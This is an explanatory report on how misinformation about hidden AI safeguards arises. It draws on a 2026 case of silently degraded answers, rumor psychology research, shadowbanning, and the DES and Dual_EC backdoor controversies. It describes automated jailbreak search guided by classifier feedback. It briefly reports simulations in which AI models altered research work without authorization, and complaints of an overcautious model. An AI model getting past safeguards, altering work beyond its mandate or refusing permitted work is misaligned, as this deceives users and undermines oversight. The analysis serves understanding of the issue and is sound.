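# Misinformation about AI safety measures and its effect on their legitimacy

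## Hidden safeguards, rumors and legitimacy

Companies that provide AI language models use safeguards, which are measures taken in training or in operation to limit harmful or forbidden use. Users usually learn about a safeguard from a refusal or a notice. Some safeguards act without any visible sign, and developers and researchers share stories about them, some of which are false. People rely on these stories when they decide whether to accept a provider's rules, work around them or support them politically.

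A blog post from June 9, 2026 shows how a rumor about hidden safeguards can start. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Silent Sabotage Mode*, Dutton described trying Claude Fable 5, a model that the American company Anthropic had released that day, on a machine-learning project. It felt to him just like Claude Opus 4.8, the company's older and weaker model. He had also read that Anthropic was limiting Fable's help with some AI research without telling the people affected. He concluded that he would never know whether he had received a deliberately weakened model.

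At least four explanations fit what Dutton saw. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a good answer once and a poor one the next time. A bug in the provider's software may have spoiled the result. The provider may have been spending less computation on each answer to save money, or a hidden safeguard may have acted. In all four cases, the user sees only a mediocre answer. A visible safeguard had stopped Dutton that day when he asked Fable to convert a text file to a PDF, and he wondered how sensitive the hidden one must be if the visible one was that sensitive. The inference is natural but weak, since a provider can tune two filters quite differently.

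### Where a safeguard can sit

The earliest place a provider can add a safeguard is in training. Providers train a model to decline certain requests, and the model does so in its ordinary prose. The user sees the refusal but can't easily tell whether the provider intended it or the model misjudged the request. Providers can also deliberately leave a skill weak during training, in which case there may be no refusal at all. Faisal (2026), in *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research*, reported that Anthropic described some of its limits as training-time caps on a narrow set of skills. To the user, a capped skill looks like one the model never learned. When the model answers a request, nothing happens that could trigger a notice, so a provider that wants to disclose such a cap has to do it mostly in writing.

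Other safeguards work on a finished model. *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, a survey by Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), calls them guardrails. These programs check a model's inputs or outputs and decide whether to intervene, for example by blocking a request, showing a warning or adapting the answer until it is harmless.

The simplest way to change a finished model's behavior is through the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. When Anthropic tested the model behind Fable 5, it found that some replies to users talking about suicide and self-harm had become worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports that the company largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat site, and planned to work on the training later. Users of the site can't see this change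 unless Anthropic publishes the prompt. Developers who use the same model through the API, the interface for other software, usually supply a different system prompt and may get different behavior.

A classifier is a separate program that sorts requests or answers, for example into allowed and flagged. A harmless request that it flags by mistake is a false positive. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned Fable's classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. The company said they triggered in under 5 percent of sessions.

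A provider can block a flagged request or use a fallback, where a different and usually weaker model answers instead. Fable 5 has both options. According to Anthropic, flagged requests in the web, desktop and mobile apps go to the most recent Opus model, and the user gets a notice naming the model. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason for the refusal and a category. Developers can choose an automatic fallback instead, which the response then records. But nothing technical prevents a provider from switching models without notifying the user.

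The most direct method is to let the model answer but change how it answers. Fortune (2026) reported that under the June safeguard the model still responds, but less effectively. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the three techniques Anthropic had named. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. Steering vectors are patterns of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains only a small number of the model's parameters. With any of these techniques, the user gets an answer that looks ordinary, with no refusal and no change of model.

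### Three states of disclosure

Where a safeguard sits doesn't determine how much people know about it. Some are announced and visible in use, such as Fable's cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic described them in the launch post, and users get a notice whenever a request falls back.

Other safeguards are mentioned in a document but invisible in use, as Fable's original limits on AI research were. Anthropic explained them in a 319-page system card but left them out of the launch post, which listed the areas the classifiers covered and promised that users would be told of every fallback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, calls the omission "quite misleading". Someone who had read only the launch post could reasonably have believed that no notice meant no safeguard. Even someone who had studied the system card knew only that the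 limits existed and couldn't tell whether they had affected a particular answer.

Outsiders can confirm a safeguard that a provider has not disclosed only if it leaks, the provider admits to it, or they infer it from the model's behavior. A claim that such a safeguard exists is hard to refute, because the absence of any document is what we would expect if it were true. A partial disclosure can even strengthen the suspicion. Willison believed that Anthropic had never before announced such silent interventions. Dutton took the announcement as proof that providers secretly steer results, and added that they might already be doing it in other areas.

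This report uses "hidden safeguard" for any safeguard that gives the affected user no notice when it acts, even if a document mentions it.

### The case for and against hiding

The main argument for concealing a safeguard is that a visible one is easier to defeat. Attackers look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and many automated methods find one by trial and error. The program sends a prompt, checks whether it got through, changes the wording and tries again. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites a method from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The method improves its prompts based on whether the classifier flags them. When refusals are visible, the program can easily check whether each attempt worked. If the safeguard only makes the answer somewhat worse, the attacker has to judge the quality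 of each answer, which is slower and less certain.

When Anthropic abandoned the hidden design on June 11, it gave a second reason for having used it. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can aim at a narrower target, so the company could release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized, but warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests for a while. If that is right, hiding a safeguard can reduce the number of people it wrongly affects, but those people can't find out that it affected them.

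One reader who commented on the essay doubted that hiding a safeguard would hold off a state for long, because a capable team would study the patterns, learn to recognize a weakened answer and treat it as a refusal. Another replied that this might be hard for a team that had never seen the model at full strength. Neither offered a test or any measurements, so I can't say who is right. The essay itself asks why, if hiding works so well, Anthropic did not also use it against cyberattacks, where the stakes seem higher.

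The main harm is to people whom the safeguard affects by mistake. Anthropic asks users to report false positives by running a feedback command, clicking thumbs-down on a fallback or filing an appeal, but users can do this only if they know the safeguard was triggered. One commenter on the essay got a fallback notice after June 11 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The weaker model's work was good enough that the commenter would not have detected the switch without the notice.

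When a safeguard is visible, users can complain about its errors. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026 to reduce false positives, though complaints may not have been the only reason. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to find such errors, and could in principle search those records for a hidden safeguard's mistakes too. But the records contain only the request, and the user often knows best what it was for.

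Concealing a safeguard also affects people it never applies to. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable at all because they couldn't tell whether their work was close enough to the forbidden area to trigger the safeguard. When a hidden safeguard is narrower, more of the people who suspect it affects their work are wrong, and they have no way to find out.

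### What technical users can check

The people who raise these suspicions are mostly technical users: developers who build products on a model, researchers who use it in their work, and people who write benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. They can read the system card and terms of service, and log every response, including any refusal reason. They can send the same request a hundred times to see whether a bad answer was due to chance, or run the same task on a competitor's model or last month's version.

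Such tests can show that answers got worse, but rarely why. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's parameters, its classifiers or the changes a provider makes to incoming prompts. The cleanest experiment would compare a model with and without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes such a pair, Fable and Mythos, which share the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. But organizations must apply for access to Mythos, so most people with suspicions can't run the comparison.

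If a safeguard silently weakens some answers, a benchmark score mixes the model's ability with the safeguard's effect. One developer who replied to Anthropic's June statement pointed out that visible fallbacks solve this problem, because testers can sort the results by the model that produced them.

### Rumor, misinformation and legitimacy

When people can't check something themselves, they compare their experiences with others'. A rumor is an unverified claim that people pass on while trying to make sense of an unclear situation, and it may prove true. Misinformation is a circulating claim that is false or misleading, whatever the intent behind it, so some rumors are misinformation and others are not. Dutton's suspicion about his own results was the beginning of a rumor, and nobody has shown it to be false.

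A claim about a safeguard can be right in some parts and wrong in others. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, wrote that before June 11 Fable had silently passed all flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had hidden its limits on AI research, but the site got the mechanism wrong. Those limits involved no fallback, and the cybersecurity and biology fallbacks came with a notice. Other claims go out of date. On November 27, 2026, more than five months after Anthropic had replaced the hidden limits on AI research, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026) presented them as current. It also called them "undisclosed" while citing the system card in which Anthropic had disclosed them.

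The hardest claims to assess are right about an effect but wrong about its motive. In November 2026, developers accused Claude of sabotaging their research. Levytam (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, reported that the company attributed some of the complaints to an overcautious model. If so, the developers who made those complaints mistook a real fault for deliberate sabotage. Neither the provider's account nor the fault itself settles whether anyone intended the effect. Anthropic has published simulations in which some models changed research work without authorization, so even actual interference needn't come from a provider's orders. For each case that follows, it helps to ask separately whether the effect was real, what produced it and whether anyone intended it.

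Legitimacy is the belief that whoever makes a rule has the right to make it and that the rule deserves to be followed. A person can dislike a rule and still consider it legitimate. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, says that the visible filters are frustrating but that Anthropic has it "within its power" to impose them. It calls only the hidden limits "damaging." Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the secrecy but also wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Telling users about the limits could answer the newsletter's complaint about secrecy, but not Willison's objection to the rule.

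Compliance means keeping within a rule, and evasion means acting to escape it, for example by using a jailbreak or moving to another product. Neither reliably measures legitimacy, since people also comply because they have no alternative and leave because a competitor is cheaper. When a safeguard is hidden, users who never learn that a request crossed a line can't deliberately avoid crossing it again, and people who were never near the line may leave anyway. Dutton planned to cancel his subscription and had already built his tools so that he could switch providers easily. He wasn't sure that switching would help, because OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, might be doing the same thing.

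## How rumors form, spread and survive denial

Dutton cared about the answers he was paying for and had no way to find out what had shaped them. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman argued that rumor depends on these two conditions. Their "basic law of rumor" holds that the amount of rumor in circulation (R) varies with how important the subject is to the people concerned (i), multiplied by how ambiguous the evidence about it is (a):

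R ~ i × a

They multiplied importance by ambiguity because they thought a rumor needs both, and the product is zero if either factor is zero. Their example was the price of camels in Afghanistan. Most Americans knew nothing about it, but they never spread rumors about it because it didn't matter to them. Importance alone isn't enough either. An employee who already has a dismissal letter has no use for rumors about whether he will lose his job.

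Ambiguity can persist even when information is available. *World War II Rumor Clinics Helped America Battle Wild Gossip*, a magazine article, lists three sources of ambiguity that Allport and Postman identified: there may be no news, people may distrust the news, or they may be unwilling to accept it. So a provider can publish an accurate statement without reducing the ambiguity if developers don't believe it.

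Looking for evidence can also make a rumor grow. *Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023) retells a case from Washington State, where residents of Bellingham found small pits in their windshields. People in nearby towns checked their own cars and found pits too. Some blamed vandals, and others wondered about sand fleas, cosmic rays and finally fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. Within a week, drivers around Seattle, 145 kilometers away, were reporting damage. The usual explanation is that the pits were ordinary wear, which people noticed only when they started checking for damage. Developers who search a model's answers for sabotage risk the same mistake, because they will find errors and may take ordinary ones for sabotage.

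Allport and Postman did not derive their law from data on rumors, and later researchers changed the factors in it. Chorus (1953) added the listener's critical sense, which should reduce rumor. Anthony (1973), in *Anxiety and Rumor*, planted rumors in four groups of eight people, selected for high or low scores on an anxiety test. The groups rated their topics as about equally important, but the rumors spread more in the anxious groups. This is slight evidence, from only 32 people, and it doesn't test whether importance and ambiguity multiply, which would require varying them together. The psychologist Ralph Rosnow later proposed four conditions: general uncertainty, anxiety, credulity (how far people believe the rumor) and a personal stake in the outcome. On Rosnow's account, if two developers find a story equally important, the more worried one is more likely to pass it on.

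### Retelling and problem-solving

Allport and Postman also studied how a story changes as people pass it on. One participant described a detailed picture to a second, who couldn't see it and repeated the description to a third, and so on down a chain. After five or six retellings, about 70 percent of the details had disappeared, a loss Allport and Postman called leveling. Participants gave more weight to the details that remained (sharpening) and bent the story toward what they expected (assimilation). The best-known picture showed a white man holding a razor. After several retellings, people placed the razor in a Black man's hand, according to *Spreading Rumors*, a psychology textbook illustration from Macmillan.

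A story about a safeguard could change in the same way. Suppose someone reads about Fable's original limits on AI research in the system card. After a few retellings, the story may be that Anthropic secretly sabotages researchers. It no longer mentions the document, its main point is now the secrecy, and it fits what many people already expect of a large company.

But the participants in these chains heard the story once and couldn't ask questions. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, who called rumor "improvised news" in 1966, saw it as a way of solving problems together, in which people who lack news they trust pool what they know and look for an explanation that fits. Fine's *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society* takes up this view and describes rumor as knowledge that people can use here and now. According to DiFonzo and Bordia's *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, people first try to understand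 an unclear situation alone, and when that fails they propose and discuss hypotheses with others, as people did in the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Starbird and colleagues (2016) write that researchers agree rumors emerge when official information is missing or comes too late.

DiFonzo and Bordia found that workplace rumors tended to become more accurate when colleagues could check claims and question each other. Anxiety and a lack of information to check reduced accuracy. Once a consensus had formed, doubters also came under pressure to go along with it. Developers constantly discuss models and question each other, but they usually can't check what a provider has done inside a closed model. They may therefore be good at correcting a rumor about a published price but not one about a hidden safeguard.

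### What a denial does

*Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) cites DiFonzo and Bordia's review of 22 studies, which found that experts most often recommended rebutting a rumor. Bordia, DiFonzo and Schulz (2000) ran experiments on rumors that an organization would close and found that denials worked better when people considered the source honest. However, perceived honesty is hard to separate from belief, because anyone who believes a denial has a reason to call its source honest.

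Berinsky varied the source itself. He used a false rumor that the 2010 US health care law would require elderly patients to meet with officials to discuss options including euthanasia. Opponents called these officials "death panels." The actual plan had included payments to doctors for counseling patients about end-of-life care.

In May 2010, Berinsky randomly assigned 1,701 American adults to read one of four news stories or none. One story contained only the rumor. Another added a correction quoting a doctors' association and a retirees' association. The other two included that correction and a denial from a politician who had helped draft the provision, a Democrat in one story and a Republican in the other. The Republican was the unlikely source because his party opposed the law.

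In the full sample, each correction raised the share of people who rejected the rumor by roughly ten points compared with the rumor alone, and the three corrections did not differ reliably. Berinsky focused on the 876 people who had passed two attention checks. Of these, 69 percent rejected the rumor after reading the Republican's denial, 60 percent after either of the other corrections and 46 percent after the rumor alone. He questioned about 700 of them again a week later:

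| What they had read | Rejected the rumor at first | Rejected it a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 58% | 57% |
| Rumor only | 43% | 43% |
| Rumor and nonpartisan correction | 58% | 51% |
| The same, plus a Republican's denial | 68% | 58% |
| The same, plus a Democrat's denial | 61% | 53% |

By then the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. Even the Republican's denial had only brought people back to about the level of those who had read nothing. Its lead over the Democrat's denial could have been due to chance even at first, so the advice to find an unlikely ally is based more on a plausible pattern than a firm result. The pattern did appear among both Republicans and Democrats, which suggests that people weren't simply following their own party. Such denials are also rare. Berinsky examined 52 evening news stories on death panels and found a Republican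 correcting the rumor in only 10 percent.

Support for the law did not follow the same pattern as belief in the rumor. Among attentive respondents, 51 percent of those who had read nothing supported the law, compared with 42 percent after the rumor alone and 48 percent after the Republican's denial. After the Democrat's denial, support was only 37 percent, although 60 percent of that group rejected the rumor. The gap between this group and those who had read nothing could be due to chance. Still, people who accept a provider's denial may not accept its policy. Berinsky thinks the rumor may also have contributed to the government's decision in early 2011 to drop a plan to pay for end-of-life counseling.

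Berinsky also worried that denials keep a rumor familiar. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe claims that are easy to process, and repetition makes a claim easier to process. In October 2010 he ran a second experiment with 1,000 people, some of whom answered extra questions that repeated the rumor. Among people who had read only the rumor, 42 percent of those who answered the extra questions rejected it, compared with 54 percent of those who didn't. Among people who had also read a correction, the figures were 58 and 62 percent. The first difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the second was far from it.

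The same experiment gives providers little reason to avoid naming the rumor they want to deny. Of the people who read both the rumor and its correction, 60 percent rejected the rumor, compared with 54 percent of those who read only the correct information. That difference could also be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if repeating the rumor weakened the correction.

Corrections may also backfire among knowledgeable audiences. Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel (2013) found that correcting the same rumor made politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, the politician who had popularized the phrase "death panel," more likely to believe it. People who know a subject well may be better at finding reasons to dismiss a correction, which would make developers harder to reassure. But such backfires seem to be uncommon. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*,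 tested corrections on 52 political issues and found none.

### Rumors about software people can't inspect

People could check the death panels rumor against the text of the law, but social media users can't read the rules that decide which posts they see, and many don't know such rules exist. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (2015) and found that 25 of them didn't know the site filtered their news feed. Some of these users thought they had missed posts by scrolling too quickly, and others assumed that a friend had stopped posting or didn't feel close enough to share things with them.

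Most of the 15 participants who knew about Facebook's filter had noticed that they saw some friends' posts far more often than others'. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about it, and they mentioned Facebook's statistics on how many people each post reached. How long someone had used Facebook made no measurable difference to whether they knew. Developers who log and compare a model's answers resemble the page managers, so they are more likely than casual users to suspect a hidden safeguard.

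Eslami and colleagues then showed all 40 participants which posts Facebook had left out. Many were surprised or angry, but by the end of the study 21 had come to appreciate the filter. When participants could choose which posts to show or hide, they changed only 17 percent on average. Two to six months later, 24 of the 30 who replied to a follow-up were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. Six were less satisfied, and one participant had left Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. The study had no comparison group, and its participants had seen exactly what the filter removed, far more than a general notice would have told them.

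Many people who post on social media suspect a more targeted practice called shadowbanning, in which a platform reduces a post's reach without telling its author. Platforms do reduce the reach of some posts. Gillespie (2022) notes in *Do Not Recommend* that YouTube and Facebook have acknowledged this most clearly, in their "borderline content" policies. It is harder to tell whether it happened to a particular person. Nicholas (2022) points out in *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* that users often can't distinguish a shadowbanned post from an unpopular one.

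In *The shadow banning controversy* (2022), Savolainen studied how users discussed shadow banning in Reddit forums about Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. She called their beliefs "algorithmic folklore," meaning stories about software that people pass on informally and that may conflict with official accounts. Users disagreed about what shadow banning meant, how common it was and whether it existed at all. Some thought posts with little reach were just bad. In *Who is the algorithm* (2023), Savolainen explains that neither users nor researchers have a baseline for how far a post should have spread. She also sees a dilemma similar to the one about jailbreaks. Publishing the rules would help some people exploit them, but hidden rules damage trust.

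Even the number of people who believe a platform has shadowbanned them has changed in the retelling. Savolainen cites a survey by Nicholas as finding that as many as a third of US social media users believe this, but Nicholas puts the figure at nearly one in ten.

Instagram told journalists in 2018 that shadowbanning was "not a real thing," and its head, Adam Mosseri, repeated the denial in 2020. Cotter's *Shadowbanning is not a thing* examined the dispute through interviews with 17 influencers and their online discussions. Some influencers accepted the denial because they assumed Instagram knew its own software best. One influencer and her colleagues at a marketing company had suspected that reusing the same hashtags caused the drops in reach, but she gave up the idea after Instagram's statement. Others trusted what they had seen and concluded that Instagram was lying.

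Both groups may have been partly wrong. An influencer's reach could have collapsed even if Instagram had no feature called shadowbanning. For example, Instagram restricted certain hashtags so that searches for them no longer showed recent posts. Instagram didn't mention this in its denial, which was about what it had designed, while the influencers were complaining about what had happened to their posts.

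Cotter uses the term "black box gaslighting" for this, meaning that a platform uses its authority over its own algorithms to undermine users' confidence in what they know, which also weakens credible criticism. Although the word suggests manipulation, a sincere denial can have the same effect if its writer considers only what the company intended. Seventeen interviews can't show how often this happens. *Platform gaslighting* later described similar experiences among Jewish, Palestinian and sex-positive creators. European law now requires platforms to tell users about many such restrictions, which gives people more to dispute than a flat denial.

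### Four predictions

If Allport and Postman were right, rumors should multiply when users notice a change they care about and the provider doesn't explain it, and a specific explanation should slow the rumors. But most participants in the Facebook study had no rumor about the filter because they had never noticed it, so a provider's silence should matter most among the people who measure and compare.

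After one secret turns out to be real, people should find the next rumor more believable, even if it is false. DiFonzo and Bordia quote an explanation that deep suspicion led people to "question the contents in a soft drink." Spiro and Starbird warn that authorities lose credibility when they label true claims as false. Both points concern distrust in general. None of these researchers ran a proper test, which would reveal a real secret to half of a group and then tell everyone the same false rumor.

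The third prediction, that a denial works only when it comes from a source the audience trusts, is probably too strong, since even the Democrat's denial helped for a while in Berinsky's experiment. It is more defensible to predict that a provider's own denial will persuade few people who already distrust it, and that the same statement from a known critic or a competitor will persuade more.

Finally, expert groups can correct a rumor's errors but also lend it authority. Developers can run comparisons and find bugs that a provider has missed. But outsiders who see respected engineers repeating a claim may treat the engineers' reputation as evidence, even if none of the engineers has tested the claim. This is the least tested of the four predictions, because the denial experiments used members of the general public and the workplace research concerned matters that employees could often check.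 The prediction would be wrong if developers' rumors were no more accurate than other users', or if outsiders gave them no extra weight.

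## Encryption standards and slowed iPhones, two cases from before AI

People who suspect a hidden control rarely find out whether they were right. For two American encryption standards and Apple's iPhones, enough evidence came out later to compare the suspicions with what the engineers had done. Technical users led the search each time, so these cases also show how well experts judge something they can't fully inspect.

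### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s, a banking customer asked IBM to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. Without encryption, a thief could tap the line, copy the message that releases the money and resend it until the machine was empty. IBM's work led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the National Bureau of Standards adopted in 1977 to protect the US government's unclassified data. The bureau later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

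DES scrambles text 64 bits at a time, in sixteen rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. Each round mixes half of those bits with part of the key and looks up the result in eight substitution tables, or S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Coppersmith explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the tables are the only nonlinear part of the cipher. If they were linear, an attacker could write all of DES as a set of simple equations and solve them for the key. Whoever chooses the numbers in the tables therefore largely decides how strong the cipher is, and could hide a flaw in them.

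The bureau published the entire cipher, including every number in the tables, but IBM withheld the rules it had used to choose those numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and also protects the US government's own communications, had advised IBM on the design. The Wikipedia article *Data Encryption Standard* quotes Walter Tuchman of the IBM team, who recalled that the agency had the team stamp its documents confidential and lock them in safes. Outsiders could see that a spy agency had influenced the cipher, but they had no explanation for its most important numbers.

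Critics, among them Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University, worried that the NSA had put a back door into the tables, a secret weakness that only the agency could exploit. They also worried that the key was so short that a fast enough computer could try every possible key. According to an internal history that the NSA later declassified, the agency tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the cut to 56 bits left about 72 quadrillion, 256 times fewer than with 64 bits.

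The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) describes two workshops the bureau held to address these worries. At the first, in August 1976, officials said that trying every key on the bureau's own computers would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought a special machine could do it in six months to ten years and would cost $10 million to $12 million to build. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

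The second workshop, in September 1977, dealt with the mathematics. Participants concluded that DES was sound but complained that they couldn't assess it completely without IBM's design rules. IBM answered that the NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the cipher and had asked the company not to discuss it.

IBM's answer was essentially true, but IBM could have said the same thing if the tables had contained a back door, so outsiders couldn't tell from the answer whether they did. By 1976 the Stanford group had reverse-engineered several of the tables' design rules. This showed that someone had chosen the numbers carefully, but someone hiding a weakness would have done that too.

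Other suspicions soon followed. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the main association of electrical engineers, warning that some of its members' publications on cryptography might violate export rules. Newspapers reported that he worked for the NSA, and they presented his letter as pressure from the agency. Further allegations included claims that the NSA had blocked research grants and that a university had removed published work from its library.

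The Senate committee's staff interviewed people at the agencies and at IBM, and the committee published its conclusions in April 1978. It found that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had "indirectly assisted" with the tables. It also found that Meyer had written on his own initiative and that no university had withdrawn anything because of the NSA. Most of the scientists consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years.

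The committee also mentioned that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring money. This is less reassuring than it seems, because a back door that only the NSA could open would not have helped thieves. The full study was classified, and the public received four pages of background and conclusions without the evidence behind them. Anyone who distrusted the government therefore had little reason to change their mind. The committee did see part of the problem. It blamed vague rules for much of the uncertainty around cryptography and asked the agencies to reduce that uncertainty.

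### What the tables were for

About twelve years later, academic research gave outsiders evidence they could check. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had been working since 1988 on a method called differential cryptanalysis. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES in 1989 without revealing how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on another cipher, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed.

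In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way and follows that difference through the encryption. DES adds the same key bits to both messages, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. If one of DES's tables turns a particular input difference into the same output difference unusually often, the attacker can predict how the difference will change over several rounds. A pair that matches the prediction reveals information about the key.

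Coppersmith revealed in 1994 that the IBM team had known about this attack since 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. He also published the team's secret design rules. For example, 32 pairs of inputs to a table share any given difference, and the team allowed no more than eight of those pairs to produce the same output difference. The team also arranged the wiring between the tables so that a difference would quickly spread to more of them.

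These choices made the attack extremely expensive. The best pattern Biham and Shamir found survives every two rounds with a probability of

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192,

or about 1 in 234. The attacker needs it to survive twelve rounds, so the chance is about 1 in 234⁶, or 1 in 160 trillion. At eight bytes per message, the attacker would have to get the target's own machine to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of chosen text. Trying all the keys takes more steps but can be done on the attacker's own computers.

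Coppersmith said the team had kept quiet because the method works against many ciphers, and publishing the rules would have revealed it. He was hardly neutral, since he had helped design the tables and admitted to strong opinions about DES. Readers could test his rules against the tables, which had been public since the 1970s, but they had to take his word for what IBM had known in 1974 and why it had stayed silent. It is also unclear who deserves the credit. Coppersmith described the tables as IBM's work, while the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, quoted in the Wikipedia article, credited the NSA's "tweaks" with improving DES.

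The designers hadn't foreseen linear cryptanalysis, a newer attack by Mitsuru Matsui. Coppersmith acknowledged that a stronger rule would have given DES more protection against it, and that as far as he remembered nobody had included such a rule.

The critics were wrong about the tables but right that the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes an explanation from Richard George, who served on one of the teams that evaluated DES in the 1970s. He said the NSA wanted DES to be as strong as possible, and that nobody planned for a longer key because nobody expected the standard to last so long. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the agency's attempt to get a 48-bit key. A cipher with excellent tables and a short key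 would have suited an agency that wanted to keep most attackers out but could afford the largest computers itself.

Little evidence shows that the suspicion kept people from using DES during the seventeen years between its adoption and Coppersmith's article. EDP Analyzer's *Data Encryption* (1978), an issue of a trade journal, describes hypothetical companies saying they "surely would not use the DES," but this was a guess about attitudes, not a survey result. DES became widely used in banking, and a version that applied it three times remained in use after the single key had become too weak.

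The clearest change was in how NIST chose the successor. In 1997 it invited cryptographers from around the world to submit ciphers and explain their design choices, and the competitors spent years publicly attacking one another's entries. The winner, designed by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST handled at least one later standard less openly. In 2006 it published a standard with several methods for generating random numbers. Encryption programs need these numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. One of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. Schneier (2007) wrote in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* that it was too slow for anyone to use willingly. In another essay from November 2007, *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, he noted that its numbers were also slightly biased.

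Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. It is easy to multiply a point by a number, which means adding the point to itself that many times. Working backward from the result to the number would take far too long. If s is the generator's secret state and x( ) stands for a point's horizontal coordinate, each step works like this:

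r = x(s × P)

output = x(r × Q), without its first 16 bits

next s = x(r × P)

The standard gave the point Q as a constant without saying where it came from. *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, which Shumow and Ferguson presented at a conference in August 2007, showed that this was a problem because whoever chose the points P and Q could have first picked the number e for which e × Q = P. Outsiders can't calculate e.

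That person could take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them match a point on the curve, which leaves about 32,000 candidates, and one of these is r × Q. Multiplying r × Q by e gives r × P, because e × Q = P, and the horizontal coordinate of r × P is the generator's next secret state. The attacker could do this multiplication for every candidate, use a little more output to identify the right one, and then predict every number the generator will produce.

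Shumow and Ferguson, who both worked at Microsoft, didn't know e for the official points, so they made their own Q from a number they knew and ran the attack on that. In every run, 32 bytes of output were enough. They wrote on one slide that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately planting a back door, since they couldn't tell whether the designer knew e. They also proposed fixing the problem by either cutting more bits from each output or generating a new random Q for each use. NIST could have adopted either fix without determining anyone's intent.

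Others had noticed the same attack earlier without drawing public attention to it, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a page by researchers who study the affair. John Kelsey of NIST later wrote that the issue had first come up in a meeting of X9, a standards committee for the financial industry.

As the finding spread, some people dropped its qualifications. Finney (2007), in *Possible backdoor in FIPS SP 800-90 PRNG*, told a cryptography mailing list about the "possibility" of a back door after the news site Slashdot had covered the story. A blog discussion from the same day, *Is there a backdoor in NIST's SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007), opened with the claim that there was one. A reply there called this unfair to the NSA and said a back door was unlikely. Schneier advised people not to use Dual_EC "under any circumstances" and wrote that NIST and the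 NSA needed to explain themselves. His advice made sense whether or not there was a back door, since the same standard offered better generators.

NIST kept Dual_EC in the standard for six more years. In September 2013, the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. According to the Times, internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) that the security company RSA then told developers to stop using Dual_EC in its BSAFE software, where it was the default. RSA had kept that default through six years of public warnings, so developers who didn't choose a generator themselves would have used the suspect one.

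The suspicion was well founded, but the evidence still has a small gap. Nobody has published the secret number e, and Project Bullrun says only that the news reports "appeared to confirm" an NSA back door. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the agency's research director, called its failure to drop support for Dual_EC after the 2007 warning "regrettable," but he did not admit that the agency had planted a back door.

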